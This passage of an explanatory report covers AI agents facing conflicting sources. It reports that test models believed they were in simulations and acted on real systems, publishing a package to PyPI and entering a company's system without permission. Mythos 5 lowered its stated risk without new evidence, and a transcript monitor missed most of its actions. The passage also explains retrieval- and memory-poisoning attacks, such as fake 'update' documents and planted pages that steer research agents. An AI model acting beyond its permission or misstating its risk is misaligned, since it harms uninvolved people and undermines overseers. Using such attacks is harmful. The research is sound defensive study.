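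The best evidence for the change of mind comes from experiments in which Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited point. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. When the edits added stronger signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. The model stopped uploading by that route only when a line stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload instead.

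In one exchange, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was proceeding despite that risk, the model called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%, although it had learned nothing new. Across many such exchanges, it withdrew its admission of risk 56% of the time and stopped or cut back what it was doing only 7% of the time. Probes of the model's internal activity found faint signs of unspoken doubt, which Anthropic considers inconclusive.

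The other two models studied in depth differ from Mythos 5 and from each other. The research model's behaviour did depend on what it believed. It stopped in every rerun where Anthropic inserted the thought that its surroundings were real, and in none where Anthropic inserted the opposite thought. Much of that case was an honest but badly reasoned mistake. The same can't be said of Opus 4.7, because it had already rejected what its testers told it about the internet. It made a shallow error about permission instead. In 75% of answers it said that it was authorised, but when asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

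A separate British test gives another reason to doubt that the false sentence is the whole explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 still took actions that went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

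### The right to instruct and knowledge of the network

In these exercises, the statement about the internet came from a party with the authority to instruct the models, and the evidence against it came from tool output, which has no such authority. A model that uses the ranking of principals to decide which facts to believe, as well as which instructions to follow, will believe the prompt however much evidence contradicts it.

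Testers usually deserve to be believed about their own test because they know how they built it. Here, Anthropic wrote the prompt but Irregular built the environment, so the sentence's accuracy depended on communication between the two companies. Anthropic also wrote it before the run began, so it could not reflect anything the model found later. Grundmann's argument for setting aside one's own evidence does not apply when the authority has never seen that evidence.

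The testers' statement that the machine had no internet access also didn't justify what the models concluded from it. If the statement were true, attempts to reach outside services should have failed. When the services answered, either the statement was false or someone had built a copy of the internet, complete with payment companies and email providers. Mythos 5 and the research model assumed there was a copy, which was a much stranger explanation than the testers' statement being false.

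Text can be the best available evidence even when an agent has no obligation to obey it. Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 transcript with a registration record added, which showed that the company had existed for years. The model already knew that the company was real, so the record made almost no difference: the model engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before. A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read from the system without changing anything. The company is not one of the model's principals and can't give it orders. But the company knows best who may enter its own system, so on that question the model should give the banner more weight than its own guess about what the testers had arranged.

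Letting tool output overrule a principal is dangerous because an attacker can write "this is only a simulation" on a web page. A rule that lets an agent accept a reason to stop from an untrusted source, but not a reason to go ahead, would remove most of this danger. However, anyone who can post a false warning could then halt the agent. This wastes a run in a security test, but it could be serious for an agent that people depend on to keep something working.

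### What each mistake would cost

The models' belief that they were in a simulation was more reasonable than it first looks. Exercises of this kind commonly include realistic details, as Anthropic points out, so a convincing website is only weak evidence that the setting is real. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulated, so "this is a simulation" will often have been the right answer before. The signs of reality also weren't independent. A careful designer who faked the certificates would probably have faked the registration page and the scanners too, so a dozen realistic details might be little better as evidence than one.

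Suppose all this is right, and the chance of the target being real was only the 5% that Mythos 5 first gave. The model could still be wrong to stop, which would waste a test run if the target was simulated, or wrong to continue, which would mean breaking into strangers' computers if it was real. By the same threshold as for payments, continuing at 5% was justified only if putting malicious software on those computers was less than 19 times (0.95 / 0.05) as bad as wasting a test run. At the revised figures of 2% and 1%, the ratios are 49 and 99. A wasted run uses up some computing time and somebody's patience, and the testers can repeat it. Most people would consider a break-in far more than 99 times as bad, especially as the strangers had never agreed to take part.

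The package did less damage than it might have. PyPI removed it within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. But Mythos 5 could not have predicted this when it published the package, since anyone could have downloaded it.

So the defence justifies the agent's belief, at least early in the runs, but not its decision to publish software to the world. The testers' word was good enough for attacking the machines they had supplied, but publishing was the action that would do the most harm if the testers were wrong.

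### "Unless explicitly instructed otherwise"

Under OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a model should act as if its side effects will be real "unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when it is probably in a simulation or a test. The stated purpose is consistency, so that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. The rule was written for OpenAI's models and did not bind Claude, but it comes closer to addressing this case than anything else in either developer's published rules.

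Whether the rule would have helped depends on how strictly one reads the exception. Anthropic's prompts said that there was no internet access, but they did not give an instruction such as "disregard effects outside this exercise". On a strict reading, the exception therefore doesn't apply, and a model following the rule would have treated PyPI as the real PyPI from the start. Mythos 5 had itself concluded that uploading to the real PyPI would be unacceptable.

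A looser reading is also natural. Someone who tells a model that it is in a simulation and asks it to break into a machine surely means that it needn't worry about the consequences. On this reading, the exception covers all four incidents, and the rule offers no protection when the principal is mistaken, which is when it is most needed. This reading would even excuse Opus 4.7 for deleting the account of someone it knew to be real, because the exception depends on what the principal said, not what the model has found out.

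Other parts of the spec would still have set some limits. OpenAI forbids high-risk activities, including hacking, deception and acquiring resources, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise them. The exercises authorised hacking a target but not looking for cryptocurrency, and only a generous reading of that authorisation would cover attacking a company that no prompt had mentioned.

A narrower exception would be safer. A principal could tell the model to disregard side effects on systems listed by name or address, and the model would treat everything else as real. The testers would then be authoritative only about the machines they supplied, which they could check. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. In its later experiments, though, a reminder to touch only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in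 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Those reruns began in the middle of an attack, so a limit stated at the outset might hold better, but it would have had to hold for more than a thousand actions in the original runs.

If a rule depends on what the model believes, the same action may or may not break it. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Under OpenAI's default, those actions would still be violations, because a model that is right about one simulation may be wrong about the next system it encounters.

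### No one to ask and no way to stop

When a principal's statement and the evidence conflict, the obvious fallback is to ask the principal, but nobody was there to answer in these runs. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried the next best option, which was to end the session. The command failed because of another configuration error. The model tried seven more times during the run and looked for the flag elsewhere between attempts.

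A working way to end the task might have prevented at least one of the other incidents. Anthropic reran the research model's transcript with an added instruction that it could end the task, without penalty, if the environment had failed. Each time, the model gave up within four turns of its target disappearing. Anthropic has since expanded training on tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, where the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. It had removed early versions of this training from Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers the removal a mistake.

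Anthropic has also added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, regardless of whether the model treats its environment as simulated. One of its existing monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

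## How language models choose between conflicting sources

The models in Anthropic's exercises had to weigh what their testers told them against what they saw on the network. An agent that reads documents will more often find that two of them disagree and that nobody has said which to believe. It may then decide by source preference, a tendency to favour information because of the source named, even when the content is the same. A model with strong source preferences treats some sources as authoritative even though nobody designated them.

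### Invented facts from invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented both the sources and their claims, because real sources differ in what they report as well as in their names. They changed single details of 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, such as a birth date or the location of a headquarters. This produced 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. The sources were fictional government agencies, newspapers, social media users and private individuals.

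The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model saw two tables that differed in one detail, a question about that detail, and two possible answers, A and B. The researchers recorded how probable the model made each answer, first with no sources named and then with a source above each table. They define source preference as

P(A, with sources named) − P(A, without sources)

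where P(A) is A's share of the probability that the model gives to A and B together. Suppose a model puts 55% on A when neither table has a source, and 70% when a government agency stands behind A and a social media user behind B. Its preference for the agency is then 15 points. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, to control for any habit of choosing the first table, and averaged the results.

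All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Overall, the models preferred government sources, then newspapers, then individuals, whether the individuals appeared under a personal name or a social media handle. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

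The measure records shifts in probability, which do not always change the model's answer. A 15-point shift from 45% to 60% reverses the model's choice, but one from 80% to 95% does not. Some shifts were also small. Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, preferred governments to social media users by only 3.4 points.

When neither table has a source, the correct answer is "Can't be answered", which the researchers offered as a third option. Most models seldom chose it. The three OLMo 2 models gave it a probability of about 1% or less, and the highest average was 59%, for Qwen2.5 32B. When the sources were named, the probability of abstaining rose in eight models and fell in three, even though the names should have made the question easier to answer. A payment agent that behaved this way would usually choose one of two conflicting account numbers and send the payment.

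### A second copy counts more than a second witness

Schuster and colleagues then gave models conflicting tables from a government agency and social media users, and repeated the users' version. When two users each presented the same table, the models' preference moved toward the users' version by 34 points on average, and all 13 models switched to preferring it. When one user's table appeared twice, the preference moved by 30 points, and every model again switched. When a single table named two users in its heading, the preference moved by only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government's version.

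A second independent source should add weight to a claim, but a repeat of the same text should not. Goldman illustrates this with a guru whose slavish followers believe whatever he says, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own word. These models did almost the opposite, giving little weight to a second named source and a great deal to repetition of the same text.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 sampled English-language news articles had a near-copy at another outlet, mostly because of news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. They also gave four models 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each was true. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

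| Model | One report | Three copies from three outlets | Three copies from one outlet | Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 0% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 62% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 0% |

The two small models treated reprints as confirmation, even with a note that all three copies came from one wire story. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies, so forcing a yes or no did not cause this.

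Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only one of the four models that always reasons before it answers, looks much better, but it also responded oddly to the note. The note should have brought acceptance back to about 64%, the rate for one report, but acceptance fell to zero and the model labeled most of the claims false. It seems to have treated a shared origin as evidence against the claim. When the three reports differed in wording and a note said that they were rewrites of one story, the model still accepted 36% of the claims.

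Schuster and colleagues told their models to assess each source's credibility and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking of sources.

Training worked better. The researchers made two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a "teacher" that stayed fixed and a "student" that they trained. The teacher saw each table once, while the student also saw versions with one table repeated. Training minimised

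0.2 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, no repeat) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repeat ‖ student, repeat)

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second teaches it to answer as if it had seen the repeated table only once. The training used newspapers and private individuals, and the test used governments and social media users. Combined with a prompt about credibility, it cut the effect of repeating an unattributed table against a government source by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government over no source at all.

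That result comes from one small model and one artificial task. Removing copies before the model reads them is simpler, and Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles with false and true claims inserted. When phi4 saw only one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the false claims instead of 57–67%, and its acceptance of true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Reworded copies are harder to find. A detector that compared wording missed all 200 articles rewritten by a language model. Another method treated a report as a copy if it named nobody and nothing new compared with an earlier, similar report. It caught most of these rewrites, but only 17% of naturally occurring derivative articles.

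### Familiar names

With real sources, a model can draw on what it learned about them in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six developers on news outlets, academic publications and online shops. They showed the models pairs of articles with the same meaning under different outlets' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and products. Several models strongly preferred some names over others, although a model judging by content alone would have had no preference. Larger models mostly had stronger preferences.

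The models' preferences depend on the topic. A paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine won 96% of its comparisons on health but 19% on computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is roughly how authority ought to work, but there were exceptions. For papers on computational linguistics, *Symmetry*, a journal of physics and mathematics, ranked above a specialist conference.

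A model's stated source preferences don't reliably predict its choices. Khan and colleagues compared models' stated rankings with their choices between labelled articles, and found that agreement between the two varied widely. GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, appeared to favour news outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but favoured those with more followers when choosing between articles. Schuster and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 38 of 195 comparisons, where a model's stated preference and its behaviour were significant in opposite directions.

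A model's preference for a source may also depend on how the source's name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the name, but in 53% when it saw the handle @apfactcheck on X. The model apparently did not recognize that both referred to the same source. If a model made the opposite mistake and took an account with a similar name for a trusted publisher's, an impersonator would benefit from that publisher's reputation. This risk is one reason for publishers to sign what they publish.

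The researchers tested whether models could set aside their source preferences, using news coverage of 3,855 events, each with an article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between articles changed which articles the models selected. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes increased their preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

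Yet the models followed instructions about what to look for. In a separate test with Amazon sellers, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest offer 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritize price. Telling a model to ignore the source may have so little effect because it removes one reason for choosing without supplying another.

### Agents that shop, book and look up papers

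*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents on the live web, using 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Each agent wrote its own search query, received up to ten results, and either selected one or more of them or searched again.

An agent should select a shop more often when its goods suit buyers better, so a high success rate does not prove that the agent prefers the shop itself. The researchers therefore split each request into requirements, such as a price limit, and a judging model that could not see the sources marked which requirements each result met. They then compared only pairs of results from different sites that met exactly the same requirements. Since position in the list also matters, they reran each list in every rotation, so that each result appeared once in each position. For each position, they checked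 whether the agent selected each of the two results when it appeared there.

Some sites face stronger rivals than others, and a simple average would penalise them. The researchers therefore fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each site a rating β, much as chess ratings allow for the strength of a player's opponents. For matched results from sites 1 and 2, the chances that the agent selects only the first, selects only the second, or treats both alike are in the proportions

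exp(β₁) : exp(β₂) : ν × exp((β₁ + β₂)/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. From the ratings they calculated how much more often an agent selects a site's results than equally good results from an average site.

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others in all three domains. Among the most common sites, preferred ones had a median advantage of 15 points, and avoided ones had a median disadvantage of 18. All 12 models preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target, another general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. Because the models agree so widely, if a company has a second model check the first one's choice of hotel, the second may share the first one's preference.

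These preferences can outweigh the user's request. The researchers compared pairs of results in which one met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and counted only the cases where the agent selected exactly one. When the worse result came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent selected the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and domains). It did so 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% when both sites were neutral.

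A site's name may explain only part of a model's preference, since the site's listings may also be clearer or more detailed. After the researchers hid web addresses and site names, restoring them raised the scores of preferred sites by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of avoided sites by 5.9. Most of the change came from the address alone. These shifts are small compared with the medians of 15 and 18, which cover only the most common sites, so other features of the listings probably matter a good deal.

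In a more direct test, the researchers swapped the source labels on two matched results and left the text unchanged. A result did better under the preferred label in every model and domain, by 2.5 to 65 points, although the smallest differences could be due to chance. The largest differences were in shopping. A source's name probably has the most influence when the agent is choosing between just two similar options.

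### Where the preferences come from

One possible cause is that models learn to use a name as a shortcut during training. Developers often train models on pairs of answers, rewarding the better one. If the better answers tend to recommend products from one shop, the model can learn to look for the shop's name instead of checking the product.

Song and colleagues reproduced this with invented shops, such as Kelto and Varnis. They trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request, and in 80% of the training pairs the better product carried one particular shop's name. In tests where both products were equally good, the models then chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time. When the shop had the better product in half the training pairs, its share stayed near 50%. Balanced training also reduced the models' preference for a real shop, Amazon, which they chose over equally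 good rivals 54–63% of the time before training and about 50% afterwards.

The experiment shows that training can produce source preferences, but not that training produced the preferences of any commercial model. Khan and colleagues tested one rival explanation, that models rank outlets by how often their names appear beside the phrase "journalistic standards" in training data. They rejected it because that frequency, measured in ten large training collections, does not predict the rankings.

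Song and colleagues propose missing information as the other cause. When a request set a price limit and a listing gave no price, some agents reasoned that a shop they favoured was usually cheap. Five models chose the favoured shop's product in 69–96% of such pairs of listings. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings reduced these rates by 3 to 28 percentage points.

A system prompt saying that the web address had no relation to price had almost no effect. Telling the models that the other shop was usually cheap lowered the favoured shop's share by 7 to 23 points. Like the instruction about Amazon sellers, this worked because it gave the model a basis for choosing. But it replaces one unchecked belief with another, and whoever writes the prompt must already know which shop the model avoids.

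### When a familiar name is good evidence

It is sensible to favour a known source when its name provides evidence that the agent cannot get more directly. In the experiments of Schuster and colleagues, the two tables were equally plausible, so their sources were the only evidence available. A civil registry records births and a stranger on social media usually does not, so it is reasonable for a model to favour the registry on a birth date. The researchers say that no ranking of sources suits every context. They consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that someone on the margins of society may have better information than official sources.

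A source's reputation is much less useful once the agent can examine the thing itself. Suppose one shop has the better product 80% of the time, as in the training experiment, so the odds are 4 to 1 in its favour before the agent reads anything. The agent then reads both listings and judges that the rival's product is better. If such judgements are right 95% of the time, this one favours the rival by 19 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 19 to 4, or a probability of 83%, that the rival's product is better. With starting odds of 4 to 1, the agent should follow the shop's reputation over its own judgement only if that judgement is right less than 80% of the time.

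By that standard, choosing the worse result 68% of the time looks like bias. But the choice may be defensible, because the judging model had only titles and snippets, and a buyer may care about refunds, late deliveries or counterfeits, which a list of requirements can leave out. Sites whose results met more requirements also tended to get higher preference scores, so the preferences have some basis in fact. Still, if an agent gives up the breakfast a user asked for in order to book a hotel through a familiar site, it should say so, because the user may not know.

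Khan and colleagues take no position on whether source preferences are desirable, but some of the preferences they found are hard to defend on any view. Models often gave different weight to an outlet's age depending on whether the text stated its age in years or its founding year. Both phrasings contain the same information, so a preference that changes between them can't reflect reliability.

### Knowing which source is better and acting on it

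A source's track record is a better reason to trust it than its name. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models two conflicting reports, along with how often each source had been right before. In separate requests, they asked which source had the better record and which report the model supported. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the models' choices changed. They also varied whether the reports were based on independent observations or the same one.

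| Model | Correctly named the source with the better record | Change in choices when the records swapped | Change in choices due to independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

All five models could identify which source had been more reliable, but Qwen3.8-27B did not use that information. GPT-6 Sol always followed the source with the better track record. Its low figure for independence may just mean that track record had already decided every choice, so independence could not change any of them. The test has no correct answer while the conflict is unresolved. When a trusted record of the disputed fact resolved it, most of the 13 models were right at least 96% of the time.

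Explicit instructions can make a model rely more on track records it already recognises. In two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence to a structured list of the reports increased the influence of track records by 39 and 47 points. An operator who wants an agent to trust the source with the better record should therefore tell it to, even if the agent can already identify that source.

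### Old and current documents side by side

A preference for some publishers over others can't help an agent choose between an old page and a new one from the same publisher. The agent has to use their dates.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about facts that had changed between monthly versions of Wikipedia. The prompts gave the current date and the date each passage had last changed, and told the models to prioritize the most recent information. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and expressed uncertainty on the rest. Replacing one irrelevant passage with an outdated one cut correct answers to 81% and raised wrong answers to 14%.

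The order of the passages affected accuracy even though their dates were shown. Given only one current and one outdated passage, Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 90% of the time when the current passage came first and 75% when it came second. Qwen2.5 7B showed the opposite pattern, at 42% and 70%. These models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better.

More recent models still have trouble with outdated text. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 changes to official advice or rules in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They checked that a model gave the current answer, then showed it one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. The models also followed current documents in 97–100% of trials. They used the text they were given, as a retrieval system should, but didn't check whether it still applied.

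Operators can make models more likely to accept outdated information by telling them to follow the documents they are given. When Llama and Qwen models received an outdated document without any instruction, they abandoned 30% and 37% of their correct medical answers, respectively. When they were told to follow the document, they abandoned 66% and 75%. A standing instruction to rely on the company's documents makes every document authoritative, including outdated ones.

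For 50 of the changes, the researchers kept the old document fixed and varied only the date of the question, so the document was sometimes valid and sometimes out of date. The models' answers hardly changed. When the prompt included the date the old advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. So whoever maintains a record should enter both the date each statement was written and the date it stops applying. For many facts nobody knows the end date in advance, but a clerk who enters a supplier's new account can at least mark the old one as closed.

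Ranking newer documents higher before the model reads them gives a smaller benefit. With one current and two outdated documents to retrieve, it reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate. Incorrect dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

Models may follow the user even when a record is clearly labelled as out of date. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave agents an address book with an expired and an active record for the same contact, while a simulated user asked for the expired one. Gemini 3 Flash handled 80% of these personal-assistant tasks correctly, GPT-5.1 62% and gpt-oss-120b 23%. Some models, including GPT-5.1, recognised that a number was no longer in use but used it anyway because the user insisted.

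### What a forced choice cannot show

Schuster and colleagues had their models answer without reasoning first, and acknowledge that other designs could give different results. Their measure depends on the model not having decided yet. A model that reasons first will usually decide while reasoning, and the final probabilities of A and B will mostly reflect what it has just written. A forced choice also rules out some of an agent's best responses to a conflict, such as opening a third document or asking the user.

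Reasoning does not reliably remove the problem. The agents in Song and colleagues' study alternated between reasoning and searching, and still had strong preferences. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models, all with reasoning switched on, on Bangladeshi customs rules that the government had amended many times. In one task, the prompt contained clauses retrieved from the official rules, followed by a false statement about which version applied. No model answered more than 25% of these questions correctly. With the same kind of retrieval but no false statement, the best model correctly answered 67% of a different set of questions about the rule in force on a given date. The gap is large, though the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

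Reading an agent's reasoning may not reveal a preference either. Some agents in Song and colleagues' study said they chose a favoured shop for its low prices when the listing gave no price, so the preference sounded like a judgement about the product. An operator can learn more by using the researchers' method on some of the company's own documents, which is to swap the source names, run the agent again and see whether it acts differently.

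## Planted documents in databases and on the web

Researchers chose which documents a model saw in the previous section's experiments, but in ordinary use the documents come from a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a database or the web and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can add a document to the searched collection can therefore try to change the model's answers. Retrieval poisoning means planting documents so that a model retrieves them and adopts a false claim.

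A planted document can mislead an agent without containing any instructions. For example, a forged entry in a supplier record can mislead even an agent that obeys its principals perfectly.

### Getting retrieved and being believed

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, set out two conditions for success: the search must retrieve the planted document, and the model must adopt its claim. In symbols,

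P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted, given retrieved)

The attacker has considerable control over the first factor. A typical retriever turns the question and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then returns the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. This measures relevance, and a false document about a supplier's bank account is just as relevant as a true one. The second factor depends on how the document reads, what the other retrieved documents say and what the model already knows.

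Later researchers usually compare their attacks with PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues first posted in 2024. Part of each planted passage resembles the question, so that the retriever will select the passage, and the rest asserts the attacker's answer. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that with five passages planted per question, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a benchmark of real search queries.

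That attacker had to know each question in advance and write five passages for it. Some newer attacks in the survey target any future question on a topic, and Lu and colleagues' ToxicRAG attack needs only one document per question.

ToxicRAG presents the false answer as an update. The planted document acknowledges that people used to accept another answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and lists institutions that supposedly agree. To persuade a model that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, the document might mention the older cast lists and then report that newly catalogued studio contracts had corrected them. Because the story explains why the model learned a different answer, the model's existing knowledge no longer counts against the claim. Genuine updates, such as a notice that a supplier has changed banks, have the same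 form.

The researchers compared the two attacks with one planted document per question. The ranges cover four models.

| Benchmark and measure | PoisonedRAG | ToxicRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions: a planted document ranked first | 90% | 47% |
| Natural Questions: attack succeeded | 30–46% | 86–91% |
| MS-MARCO: a planted document among the top five | 88% | 66% |
| MS-MARCO: attack succeeded | 34–43% | 61–63% |

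PoisonedRAG's documents did better with the retriever and worse with the models. On MS-MARCO, dividing successes by retrievals gives an adoption rate of at least 92% for ToxicRAG and between 39% and 49% for PoisonedRAG. (The true rates may be higher, because the retrieval figures include planted documents meant for other questions.)

These results are better evidence of how often models adopt planted claims than of how often a search retrieves them. The Natural Questions test had only 115 to 127 genuine passages beside 100 planted ones, so the search was almost certain to find the planted ones. The models were also small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

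### Agents that stop looking

An agent that searches several times has more chances to notice that a page is wrong. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tests whether agents use those chances. The researchers took 641 hard questions that require a chain of searches, along with wrong answers that other models had given, and wrote a page supporting each wrong answer. The agents ran on two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

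When the researchers put the page straight into the search results, the agents gave the planted answer about 80% of the time. Whether the page appeared in the first search or the fifth made little difference. When the researchers left the pages among more than 100,000 genuine documents for the agents to find, the larger agent gave the planted answer to 22.9% of questions. Pages that each supported a single fact, rather than matching the whole question, still succeeded 18.5% of the time.

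If adoption was also about 80% among the 100,000 documents, the larger agent encountered the planted page on roughly 29% of questions (0.229 / 0.80). The attacker's main obstacle was getting the page retrieved, which becomes easier as the attacker learns more about what the agent will be asked.

After seeing a planted page, the agents searched less and reported more confidence. They stopped looking for an answer and tried to confirm the one they had, and they often gave that answer even when they found no support for it. An operator who lets an agent act whenever its stated confidence is high would therefore let it act on planted answers.

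The test put the agents at a disadvantage because they seldom had a right answer to weigh against the false one. Even without planted pages, the larger agent answered only 21.9% of the questions correctly. A stronger model would have the right answer more often. Salesforce also promotes its own protective software in the same article, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the test.

### Agents that plan from what they read

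Deep research agents write long reports from many searches, and they decide what to look up next partly from what they have already found. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) showed how this helps an attacker. The agent looks at its first search results, then divides the question into subtasks. If planted documents are among those results, one subtask may concern the attacker's subject. Searching for that subject then brings up more of the attacker's documents, since few other people have written about it.

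In one run, the researchers asked the agent about the state of commercial fusion power. The planted articles claimed that the usual magnetic approach had failed and that sonofusion, which relies on sound waves, had replaced it. Each article argued one step of the case and cited the others as independent findings. The agent made sonofusion a subtask, and 86% of the documents it retrieved were planted.

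A single yes or no can't describe the damage to a long report, so the researchers devised a score. A judging model extracts 30 claims from the report and marks those that match the planted documents. Each claim has a weight: 4 for a plain fact, 5 for a recommendation, 6 for a comparative judgement, 7 for a causal explanation and 8 for a framing claim, which tells the reader how to see the whole topic. The score is

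(total weight of the affected claims) / (total weight of all claims)

In a report with 15 factual and 15 framing claims, the total weight is 180. The report would score 27% if six framing claims were affected and 13% if six factual claims were. The researchers chose these weights, but the score also rose with the number of planted documents under the other weightings they tried.

Five planted documents produced an average score of 26.4% across 25 questions. Forecasts were the most vulnerable, at 35%. Comparisons of methods were the least vulnerable, at 14%, probably because comparing methods requires the agent to look at alternatives.

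The researchers tested whether the plan or the number of planted documents caused the harm. They took lists of subtasks from runs with one and five planted documents, then carried out each list with one or five planted documents in the search pool.

| List of subtasks came from a run with | One planted document in the pool | Five planted documents in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| One planted document | 14.1% | 14.1% |
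| Five planted documents | 22.8% | 29.5% |

Adding four more documents made no difference when the agent's plan didn't lead it to search for them. A filter that checks each search separately would miss the attack, because the attacker has already influenced what the agent searches for.

More rounds of search changed the form of the false material more than its amount. With three planted documents, the score stayed between 13% and 16%. But a shallow report on industrial policy presented the attacker's story as recent theories that challenged the idea of a neutral market, while a deeper report presented it as mechanisms and measurements. A reader can discount a named theory, but after several rounds of summary the same content looks like ordinary fact.

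The researchers' defence repeats the user's original question in the agent's prompt each time the agent proposes new subtasks or follow-up questions. On ten questions, which were evidently more vulnerable than the full set of 25, this cut FORGE's score from 38.5% to 18.3% and improved the quality of the reports. Two older attacks scored 23.0% and 18.8% on the same ten questions without any defence, so the defence roughly eliminates FORGE's advantage over them.

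Reminding an agent of its original question works by keeping it on the subject, so it doesn't help when the planted false claim answers that question. An agent that keeps reminding itself to find a supplier's account number will still find a planted page that gives a false one.

The main tests used GPT-4o mini for searching, o4-mini for planning and GPT-4.1 for writing, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The researchers simulated web search without the spam filters and site reputations that real search engines use, and they treat their scores as an upper limit. On two other research programs, the attack scored 15.9% and 7.5%.

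### False facts in an agent's memory

Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, so a false claim they read during one task can affect later ones. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a scenario from the security company Forcepoint. An agent reads a web page about travel disruption, where hidden text calls ABC Travel Support the official emergency booking provider, and stores this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the agent recommends ABC.

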